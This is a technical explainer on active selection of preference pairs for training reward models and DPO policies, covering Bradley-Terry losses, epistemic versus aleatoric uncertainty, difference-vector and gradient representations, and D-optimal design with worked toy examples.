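# Choosing diverse preference pairs in a model's own representation space

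## Preference pairs, reward models and redundant labels

Developers of large language models use human comparisons to steer what the models write. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. A training algorithm then uses thousands of these judgements to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, or to adjust the language model directly. The judgements are expensive and often inconsistent, so the choice of which pairs to label matters. Some methods select pairs using the hidden states of the model being trained (the vectors it computes on the way to an output), its uncertainty, or the gradients of its reward. Researchers use these methods to find pairs that differ in those terms from the pairs already labelled.

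### From a comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a running example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up one preference pair. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write an ideal response, especially when the goal is tone or safety and no single response is correct.

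The two answers in this pair differ in at least three ways: one is right, one is longer, and one hedges. The label doesn't show which difference led to the annotator's choice. Only other pairs, such as a long wrong answer and a short right one, can separate the effects of these differences.

To learn from such data one needs an assumption that links hidden scores to visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

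$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the two responses have rewards of 2 and 1. The difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 annotators in 100 should choose the first. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters until the observed choices become as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss over $n$ pairs is

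$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes as logistic regression on reward differences. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the first response and 1.31 if the annotator picks the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap has size $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$ for the winner's lead over the loser: 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one. A label that confirms what the model already predicts with confidence hardly changes it, and this is the simplest sense in which someone can waste a label.

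In practice, the reward model is a pretrained language model with its final output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, usually from the hidden state at the last token. When that layer is linear, the reward gap depends on the pair only through the difference between its two hidden states, called the pair's difference vector.

### Training a policy without a separate reward model

In the older pipeline, a developer first fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. The language model is the policy $\pi$, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The algorithm maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for diverging from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model before reinforcement learning.

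Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, removes the middle step. The penalized problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

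The normalizer $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards under one prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy in training. DPO puts $\hat r_\theta$ into the same logistic loss as before and trains the policy on it directly.

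With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward gap of 1 (again a 73% preference) requires training to raise the probability of the first response relative to the second by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 10% increase on each of roughly a hundred tokens is enough.

The cancellation fails for cross-prompt comparisons, because responses to different prompts have different normalizers. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics*, an explicit reward model does not have this restriction, so annotators can be given a wider range of pairs.

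### The selection loop

Nearly all methods for choosing pairs fit one procedure, which Shen and colleagues write out as a short algorithm. It begins with a small labelled set, because the first round of scoring needs a trained model.

1. Draw a pool of candidate pairs: prompts with two responses each and no labels.
2. Score the candidates with the current model. The scoring rule is where the methods differ.
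3. Send the highest-scoring batch to annotators.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and retrain the model.
5. Repeat until the labels have used up the budget.

A developer might draw 10,000 candidate pairs and label 2,000 of them in ten rounds of 200. The natural control is to pick each batch at random and compare the resulting models at the same number of labels.

Textbook active learning often collects one label at a time and updates the model after each. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, explain that this doesn't carry over because annotators work in parallel and retraining a large model after every label takes far too much compute. They also distinguish between methods that select from a fixed pool and methods that generate new responses for labeling. A fixed pool is convenient for research because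 experimenters can take a dataset with human labels, hide the labels, and reveal only those for the pairs the method selects.

### What another label can settle

An obvious score is the model's uncertainty about which response the annotator will choose, but two different situations can produce the same uncertain prediction. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) separated reducible (epistemic) uncertainty from irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, and conjectured that the epistemic part is the better guide to which labels are worth having. For preference data, the aleatoric part is annotator noise.

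Imagine two reward models that fit the existing labels equally well. For one candidate pair, the first model gives a 90% chance that the annotator prefers the left response, and the second gives 10%. For another pair, both models give 50%. The average prediction is 50% in each case, but a label on the first pair will provide strong evidence against one of the models, while a label on the second won't help choose between them.

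The entropy decomposition in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, makes this exact. Entropy $H$ measures unpredictability, and a fair coin has one bit of it. With $X$ for the candidate pair, $Y$ for the label and $\theta$ for the unknown parameters,

$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid X,\theta)\big].$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the epistemic part, which is what the label would reveal about the parameters, and the second is the noise that would remain if the parameters were known. Both candidates have a total of one bit. For the candidate the two models disagree on, 0.53 bits are epistemic and 0.47 are noise, while for the other the whole bit is noise. A rule based only on how close predictions are to 50% treats the two candidates the same, and will keep requesting labels for a question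 on which annotators are evenly split.

Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%, so the noise isn't small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes disagreement to instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity, and adds that a labeller may reward a confident but wrong answer. More labels can establish that annotators split 65 to 35 over some contrast, but they won't make the annotators agree more. Noise also slows down the learning that is possible. *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that less noise indirectly means less epistemic uncertainty too.

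Where the line falls depends on the assumed model. *RewardUQ* follows the common convention that all annotators share the same fixed reward function and all randomness comes from the final choice. Liu and colleagues object that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. If half of them like bullet points and half dislike them, a single Bradley-Terry reward treats their consistent disagreement as random. Collecting more anonymous labels won't help with this, but recording who gave each label might.

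### Three pairs and two kinds of variety

Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can fill most of a batch with redundant pairs. Suppose a reward model is uncertain how to score politeness. Every pair in the pool that contrasts a polite answer with a rude one then gets a high uncertainty score. Since the model isn't updated until the whole batch is labeled, the 200 highest-scoring pairs may all test the same question. Melo and colleagues identify this as a central failure of naive uncertainty scoring in batches. Preventing it requires considering how the chosen pairs relate to one another. D-optimal selection, for instance, does this by scoring a set of pairs jointly.

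Three pairs show what that account has to capture.

- **Router, manners.** The prompt is "How do I reset my router?" Both responses give the right steps. One is polite and the other is rude.
- **Cake, manners.** The prompt is "What can I use instead of eggs in a cake?" Both responses suggest a workable substitute. One is polite and the other is rude.
- **Router, facts.** The prompt is the router question again. Both responses are polite. One gives the right steps and the other gives wrong ones.

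Suppose a reward has just two parts: $a$ points for a polite response and $b$ points for a correct one. The reward gap is $a$ in both manners pairs and $b$ in the router-facts pair. If the budget covers two labels and both go to the manners pairs, they give information only about $a$, and $b$ could be 10 or −10 without changing the fit. The resulting reward model has no basis for ranking a rude correct answer against a polite wrong one. If the labels go to the two router pairs instead, one gives information about $a$ and the other about $b$.

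Someone who looked only at the prompts would make the opposite choice, because the two manners pairs concern networking and baking, while the two router pairs share a question word for word. Prompt-level diversity is variety among the prompts, regardless of the responses being compared. Pair-level diversity refers to how much the contrasts between responses vary. The methods represent these contrasts by difference vectors or by gradient features (the corresponding differences between reward gradients). The two manners pairs have prompt-level diversity but lack pair-level diversity.

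Real preference datasets repeat the same contrasts. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses in each pair, across seven datasets. For each dataset they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a vector using a few features from a fixed list. With 32 features per dataset, about four of them active in any one pair, they recovered on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance at predicting the labels. In the data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, 45% of pairs differed in Markdown-style formatting.

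These figures probably overstate the repetition in preference data at large, because Movva and colleagues first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. This filtered out contrasts like the router-facts one. The short list also doesn't account for a third of the reward model's advantage, some of which could come from rare but very important contrasts.

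Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received identical instructions for starting conversations. PRISM's builders sampled responses independently from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's builders asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ in substance. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how the responses were sampled. More generally, they argue that a dataset can't measure preferences on an axis if the two responses in each pair never differ on it, however many prompts the dataset contains.

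The two manners pairs may not be redundant, because a preference may depend on the prompt. If people want courtesy from technical support but don't care about it in recipes, the cake label adds information that the router label could not. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which applies interpretability tools to preference data, treats this as something to check, since labels may reward a response feature only in contexts where it makes sense or across the dataset as a spurious correlate. Movva and colleagues have evidence on both sides. Reddit users reward jokes and informality while annotators in two other datasets mark them down, though the datasets differ in people as well as prompts. But adding the prompt to the text embeddings did not improve the prediction of labels. They suspect this is because responses already reveal much of what was in the prompt.

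Two pairs are therefore redundant only relative to a representation. If the learner encodes politeness the same way under every prompt, the two manners pairs have nearly the same difference vector, and a pair-level method will skip one of them. This saves a label, but it misses a real difference if annotators value politeness more under some prompts than others. The practical question is whether choosing pairs for variety in the learner's representation gives a reward model better coverage than using the same number of labels on varied prompts. Better coverage means that the labels determine the reward more fully in the directions that matter for the responses the model will later score.

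## How a comparison becomes a vector

A selection method turns each preference pair into one or more vectors so that it can measure how similar two pairs are and judge whether they test the same contrast. The four main kinds of vector are an embedding (a vector that represents a text) of the prompt alone, an embedding of the prompt and response together, the difference between the two responses' last-layer features, and the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards.

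Suppose a toy model encodes a prompt and response with three numbers: topic (5 for routers, −5 for cakes), politeness (1 or 0) and correctness (1 or 0). The polite, correct router answer is (5, 1, 1), the rude one is (5, 0, 1) and the polite wrong one is (5, 1, 0). The two cake answers are (−5, 1, 1) and (−5, 0, 1). Real models use thousands of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning.

### From the prompt to the difference vector

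The prompt embedding takes the least compute, because the model reads each prompt only once and doesn't have to generate responses before pairs are chosen. In the toy model it contains only the topic, so the two router pairs have identical embeddings and the cake pair lies 10 units from both. Melo and colleagues use prompt embeddings to favour batches with widely spread prompts, alongside a separate score for the responses. The prompt embedding alone can't distinguish comparisons that share a prompt.

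For a joint embedding, the model reads the prompt followed by the response, and the method keeps the hidden state at the last token, which depends on all the text before it. This takes one pass through the model per response. Shen and colleagues feed joint embeddings into a small reward network. Each joint embedding describes only one response, so a method that compares pairs has to combine two of them. If it joins the two vectors end to end, topic dominates the distances between pairs. For example, router-manners is 1.4 units from router-facts and 14.1 from cake-manners. The method would therefore still mostly choose varied prompts.

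Subtraction removes the topic. Write $h(x,y)$ for the features that enter the reward model's final linear layer. The difference vector is

$$d = h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2).$$

Both manners pairs now become (0, 1, 0) and the facts pair becomes (0, 0, 1), which takes only the two passes and a subtraction. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) requires any pair representation to change sign when the two responses swap places, and the difference vector does this automatically. The outer product $dd^\top$ stays the same under the swap, so a record built from outer products doesn't depend on which response the annotator saw first.

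Subtracting one response's representation from the other's removes only what the prompt adds equally to both. If a model encodes courtesy one way in technical support and another way in recipes, two pairs that contrast a polite response with a rude one, one pair from each topic, will still have different difference vectors.

The difference vector also leaves out everything below the last layer. This doesn't matter when training changes only the final layer, but developers often train the whole network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) is an early example of this problem. Its uncertainty estimate assumed a linear reward, which real reward models don't have, so the practical version of its algorithm used the model's predicted probability instead. Gradients are another way to handle nonlinear rewards.

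### Gradients, with the difference vector as a special case

The gradient of a reward lists, for every parameter, how fast the reward changes as that parameter increases. A pair's gradient feature is

$$g = \nabla_\theta r(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_2).$$

The logistic loss gives this vector a direct meaning. If the annotator prefers $y_1$, the gradient of the loss on that pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)\, g.$$

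Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters along $g$, or along $-g$ if the annotator prefers $y_2$. Two pairs with parallel gradient features move the model along the same line, however different their texts are.

Now take a reward with a linear head, $r(x,y) = w^\top h_\psi(x,y)$, where $w$ holds the head's weights and $\psi$ the parameters of all the layers below. The derivative of $w^\top h$ with respect to $w$ is $h$, so the gradient with respect to the head is the feature vector itself. For the whole model,

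$$g = \begin{pmatrix} h_\psi(x,y_1) - h_\psi(x,y_2) \\ (J_1 - J_2)^\top w \end{pmatrix},$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ contain the derivatives of the two hidden states with respect to $\psi$. The top block is the difference vector. If the lower layers are frozen, the bottom block disappears and the two representations are the same.

The bottom block can contain a contrast that the top one lacks. Suppose a model has a single hidden unit, $h = v_1 p + v_2 c$, where $p$ is politeness and $c$ is correctness, and its reward is $r = wh$. If $w = 1$, $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 0$, the model rewards only politeness. Both responses in the router-facts pair are polite, so both have $h = 1$ and their difference vector is zero. The gradient of $r$ with respect to $(v_1, v_2)$ is $w(p,c)$, which is (1, 1) for the right answer and (1, 0) for the wrong one, so the difference is (0, 1). A label on this pair would change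 $v_2$, the parameter that determines whether the model rewards correctness. Selection by gradients could therefore choose this pair, which selection by last-layer differences would skip.

This extra information takes more computation and storage, because a gradient needs a backward pass as well as a forward one and has one entry per trainable parameter. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) score 3,000 candidate pairs in each round, from 1,000 prompts with three responses each. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per entry, full gradient features for that pool would fill about 42 terabytes. They compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which reduces the total to about 50 megabytes and leaves the passes through the model as the main burden. They argue that human labels typically cost far more than this computation, which is plausible for expert annotators but less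 so for cheap ones.

Gradient features describe small steps from the current parameters, but training takes many steps. A gradient's size also depends on response length, so Lin and colleagues rescale gradients to unit norm. They write that raw gradients favour short responses in one place and long responses in another part of the paper.

For DPO, the implicit reward's gradient feature is $\beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$, since the reference policy doesn't depend on $\theta$. A DPO policy has no head that outputs a single score, so using a difference of last-token hidden states is an approximation, not an exact block of this gradient.

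### Frozen, trained and outside features

The vectors also depend on which model computes them. A developer can compute features once from a frozen base model and store them, which keeps the distances between pairs fixed. Shen and colleagues store embeddings this way and put a network with three hidden layers on top, which takes a few minutes to retrain on 10,000 annotations. But they select pairs using features from the network's last hidden layer, and these change in every round. They conjecture that the approach works because language-model embeddings are already close to linear in the reward, and they acknowledge that it depends on the embeddings being informative.

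Features from a reward model in training can adapt to what annotators care about. If annotators ignore formatting, training can shrink the differences due to formatting, leaving more labels for pairs that differ in other ways. But early labels might also bias the selection. A model trained mostly on pairs that differ in politeness may develop features that separate degrees of politeness finely but barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Selection in that space would then continue to favour pairs that differ in politeness.

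An outside sentence encoder is small and gives every learner the same vectors. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes one such encoder, e5-large-v2 (about 335 million parameters), as strong on similarity and retrieval but without explicit ability to model rewards. Training for similarity can work against preference selection, because a correct answer and a wrong one may share nearly all their words. But Movva and colleagues got their results from differences between text embeddings, so general-purpose embeddings contain a lot of what annotators respond to.

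Lin and colleagues object that selecting data with outside features implicitly assumes every model needs the same labels. To test this, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both resulting models on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for the second model and the worst for the first, so the best data can depend on the learner, at least for this small model. The experiment doesn't show that selecting with the learner's own gradients would have found the best dataset, and they used an outside encoder, Sentence-BERT, to divide the data.

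### What retraining does to old distances

Labels stay valid when a model changes, but the vectors computed for the labelled pairs may not. Suppose that in round one a model encodes politeness as (1, 0) and correctness as (0, 1), and that all the labels so far concern politeness, so the first direction counts as covered. If retraining swaps the two coordinates of the hidden state and the two weights in the head, every reward stays the same. But a new politeness pair now has the vector (0, 1), which looks uncovered, and a correctness pair has (1, 0), which looks covered. A method that compares new vectors with the old record would therefore choose more politeness pairs to label next.

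Retraining can also rescale the space. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the rewards unchanged but doubles every distance. A fixed threshold for "different enough" would therefore mean something else after each round.

The remedy is to recompute the vectors of all labelled pairs with the new model before comparing anything with them. Lin and colleagues do this for their gradients. They label 50 pairs per round, so after ten rounds they have 500 old pairs to process, a modest addition to the 3,000 new candidates. The model doesn't change within a round, so the same vectors serve for the whole batch.

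### The blind spot

Recomputing vectors doesn't help if the features don't capture the relevant difference between the answers. Suppose a frozen encoder represents politeness and length but not correctness. In the router-facts pair, both answers are polite and equally long, so they have the same features and $d = 0$. The reward gap $w^\top d$ is then 0 for every $w$, and the predicted preference is always 50%. If 95 annotators in 100 prefer the right answer, the average loss on this pair stays at 0.69 no matter how many labels are collected, compared with 0.20 for a model that predicts the true proportion.

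A method that favors new directions gives a pair with a zero vector the lowest possible score, so it never chooses the pair and the problem goes undetected. A method that favors predictions near 50% ranks the same pair at the top and keeps it there, because labels never change the prediction. This wastes labels, though someone who read them would see that annotators agreed while the model's prediction stayed near 50%. Zhao and Jun's guarantees exclude this case because they assume that some weight vector reproduces the preference probabilities exactly and gives every pair in the pool a nonzero reward gap.

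Exact zeros hardly ever occur in decoder-only language models, the kind behind most chatbots. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different texts almost surely get different last-token states. Under their assumptions, the parameter settings that make two texts collide have probability zero at random initialization, and gradient descent doesn't lead into them. They also compared 100,000 texts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B's final layer, the closest two texts were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to output distributions, with the same caveats. Neither result covers sentence encoders with other architectures.

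This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the theorem also holds for a randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing about correctness or courtesy. A nonzero difference can also be too small to matter. Suppose a method scores a pair by the squared length of its difference vector, divided by one plus the number of labels already collected in that direction. A manners pair whose difference has length 1 starts with a score of 1. A facts pair whose difference has length 0.01 starts with 0.0001, so the method would label 10,000 manners pairs before it chose one facts pair. The reward model would also need a very large weight to use such a small difference, and the usual penalties discourage large weights.

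Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an exact account of what missing distinctions cost. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability, across annotators, of preferring one response to another, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that the embedding $\phi$ can't tell apart. For any reward $r$ built on $\phi$, the loss above the theoretical minimum is

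$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the second probability predicts the first. The first term is the price of the blind spot. In the router example, $\bar p = 0.95$ and $\tilde p_\phi = 0.5$, which gives the same 0.49 as above. The second term is the cost of forcing the preferences that remain visible into a single score.

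Better features can move the loss from the first term to the second. Dong and colleagues consider three responses where two thirds of preferences favour $y_1$ over $y_2$, two thirds favour $y_2$ over $y_3$, and two thirds favour $y_3$ over $y_1$. If an embedding merges $y_1$ and $y_3$, the model has to predict that 50% of preferences favour $y_1$ over $y_3$, when the true figure is one third. An embedding that separates all three responses removes this constraint, but no set of scores can rank $y_1$ above $y_2$, $y_2$ above $y_3$, and $y_3$ above $y_1$. The best single reward still predicts 50% for every pair, and the excess loss on each pair is 0.057 with either embedding.

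In tests with jokes, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that the first term fell and the second rose as they added embedding dimensions, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. A richer embedding that keeps everything in the smaller one still allows every reward the smaller one does, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. The observed increases probably come from how they constrained or fitted the reward, and they aren't a reason to prefer poor features. For pair selection, it matters more that richer features expose real disagreements among annotators, and a method that seeks new directions may use labels on them.

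Training the embedding along with the reward is not guaranteed to solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues analyse a loop that refits both in each round while the responses shift towards those with higher reward. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of preference cycles has to decrease between rounds.

### Do the features contain what people judge by?

A check requires a list of the criteria people use to judge responses. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) proposes 21 categories of preference. When 50 raters gave reasons for preferring one chatbot response to another, they chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. Offering people a list probably encourages them to pick something from it, but the result suggests that the broad distinctions number in the dozens. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a similar idea. It finds directions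 in a language model's last-token state that separate preferred from rejected responses, then builds a small reward head using only those directions.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested the features more directly. They froze a range of models and trained one linear layer on the last-token state to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A linear probe suits this test because a linear reward head uses the features in the same way. The results below are for their baseline, an instruction-tuned Llama model, and for GPM, a reward model of the same family and size.

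| Probe accuracy | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, two classes | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Harmlessness, three classes | 75.6% | 87.3% |
| Correctness, two classes | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Correctness, three classes | 46.5% | 51.5% |

Harm seems easy to read from these features, but degrees of correctness seem much harder. Three-class accuracy on correctness ranged from about 27% to 52% across the models in the paper's main comparison. If the features explain this low accuracy, selection in representation space is most likely to undervalue contrasts like router-facts.

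There are reasons to doubt that it does. Each probe was trained for one pass over about 13,000 examples in batches of 128, or roughly 100 updates at a low learning rate, so some may be undertrained. Human ratings of partial correctness are also noisy. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on two-class complexity, which suggests that their probes always predict the more common label. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Huo and colleagues say their baselines had already been through some of it.

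They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a language model. For every quality, three-class probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the language model's win rate. More preference data could have improved both independently, so the correlation doesn't establish that better features caused the higher win rates.

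## Measuring what a set of pairs already covers

Even if the features separate the contrasts that annotators care about, a selection method still has to track which contrasts the existing labels cover and calculate what another label would add. For a linear reward under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information matrix can be used for both.

### What one comparison contributes

Write $z$ for a pair's difference vector from here on, so that $d$ can stand for the number of features. With head weights $w$, the model predicts that the annotator prefers the first response with probability $p = \sigma(w^\top z)$. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator does so and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood $\ell$ of the label is the logistic loss with its sign reversed, so its gradient is $(y-p)\,z$. Since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, differentiating again gives

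$$\nabla^2 \ell = -p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood bends as the weights change. A sharp bend rules out most alternative weights, while a flat likelihood leaves them open. The label $y$ has dropped out, so a developer with an estimate of $p$ can compute a pair's contribution before anyone labels it. Contributions from independent labels add up, and the Fisher information of $n$ pairs is

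$$\mathcal{I}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

With many labels, the estimated weights approximately follow a Gaussian centered on the true weights, with covariance $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$. They therefore vary less in directions where there is more information.

The outer product $zz^\top$ records which direction the pair tests. For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top zz^\top u = (u^\top z)^2$, which is large when $z$ is long and points along $u$, and zero when $z$ is perpendicular to $u$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.0475 at 0.95, so a label on a 95% pair counts about a fifth as much as one on a 50% pair with the same $z$. Shen and colleagues compare such a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where we learn little about either player's ability from the result.

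A fairly predictable label can add more information than an unpredictable one if the contrast between the two answers is strong enough. Two nearly identical answers give a prediction near 50%, but their difference vector is close to zero, so a label on them adds almost nothing. In a model with one feature and a weight of 1, the information is $z^2p(1-p)$. This is 0.20 at $z=1$, peaks at 0.44 near $z=2.4$, where the predicted preference is 92%, and drops to 0.17 at $z=5$.

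### Reducing the matrix to a number

Take two features, politeness and correctness. Suppose the labelled pairs are five politeness contrasts, each with difference vector (1, 0), and one correctness contrast, (0, 1). Leaving out the $p(1-p)$ weights for now, the information matrix is $V = \mathrm{diag}(5,1)$. There are three candidates for the next label:

- A = (2, 0), a very polite answer against a very rude one, equally correct;
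- B = (0, 1), a correct answer against a wrong one, equally polite;
- C = (1.5, 1), a polite correct answer against a rude wrong one.

To rank them, a method has to reduce each resulting matrix to a number, and statisticians have several criteria for this. D-optimality maximizes the determinant. The weights compatible with the labels form an ellipsoid around the estimate, with axes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $V$, so a larger determinant means a smaller volume. A-optimality minimizes the trace of $V^{-1}$, which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. G-optimality minimizes the largest variance of the predicted reward gap over a chosen list of target pairs, where the variance for a pair with difference vector $t$ is $t^\top V^{-1}t$.

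| Next label | Determinant (D) | Summed variance (A) | Variance at target (0, 1) (G) | Variance at target (1, 0) (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| A | 9 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| B | 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 12.25 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The criteria lead to different choices even here. C is best under D-optimality because it adds information about both weights. B is best under A-optimality because most of the remaining variance is in the correctness weight. Under G-optimality, B is best if the reward model will be used to judge correctness, and A is best if it will be used to judge manners.

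D-optimality guards against directions with no information, since a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero, but it lets abundant information in one direction make up for scarcity in another. For example, eigenvalues of 100 and 0.1 give a higher determinant than eigenvalues of 3 and 3 (10 versus 9), but also a much higher summed variance (10.01 versus 0.67). A-optimality guards against this by minimizing the summed variance. G-optimality guards against poor predictions on particular responses, which makes it the closest of the three to the kind of coverage needed here, but those responses have to be specified in advance.

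Shen and colleagues choose D-optimality largely for convenience, because it avoids inverting the matrix, which A-optimality requires, and listing targets, which G-optimality requires. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefer D-optimality because it spreads information over all directions, and a reward model with little information in any one direction can misrank responses. But A-optimality would be safer by that reasoning, as the eigenvalue example shows.

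A better argument for the determinant is that the way it ranks candidates doesn't depend on the units of the features. If retraining replaces every $z$ by $Tz$ for some invertible matrix $T$, every determinant is multiplied by $\det(T)^2$, so the ranking stays the same. The doubled or swapped features described earlier therefore don't affect D-optimal selection, as long as the developer recomputes the old vectors. Stretching one feature more than another can still change which pair A-optimality favours.

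### Why a repeated direction scores less

Comparing determinants directly would mean computing one for each candidate. The matrix determinant lemma reduces this to a single score per pair:

$$\det(V + zz^\top) = \det(V)\,\big(1 + z^\top V^{-1} z\big).$$

This holds because $V + zz^\top = V^{1/2}(I + uu^\top)V^{1/2}$, where $u = V^{-1/2}z$. The middle matrix stretches vectors along $u$ by a factor of $1 + u^\top u$ and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so its determinant is $1 + u^\top u = 1 + z^\top V^{-1}z$.

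The novelty score is $s(z) = z^\top V^{-1}z$. With $V = \mathrm{diag}(5,1)$, A scores $4/5 = 0.8$, B scores $1/1 = 1$ and C scores $2.25/5 + 1 = 1.45$. A has the longest vector but the lowest score, because it lies entirely along the direction that five labels already cover.

After a label on some pair $b$, the score of any other pair becomes

$$s_{\text{new}}(z) = s(z) - \frac{(z^\top V^{-1} b)^2}{1 + s(b)}.$$

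A candidate's score drops by an amount that depends on its overlap with $b$. If the developer labels B, C drops from 1.45 to 0.95 because it shares the correctness contrast, while A stays at 0.8. An exact repeat of B drops from $s$ to $s/(1+s)$, which is from 1 to 1/2, and then to 1/3 and 1/4 as more repeats are labeled. The score never reaches zero, which is appropriate for noisy labels because another label on the same contrast still reduces the variance.

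### What the weights change

Now bring back $p(1-p)$. Suppose the reward also has a term for length whose weight is already known. This term affects the predictions without adding anything to estimate, so the three candidates can have predicted preferences of 50%, 60% and 95% whatever their difference vectors. Keeping the same $V$ for simplicity (a full calculation would weight the old labels too), the scores become

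- A: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20,
- B: 0.24 × 1 = 0.24,
- C: 0.0475 × 1.45 ≈ 0.07.

B now wins, and C falls to last place. C covers the most ground, but the annotator's answer is almost certain in advance.

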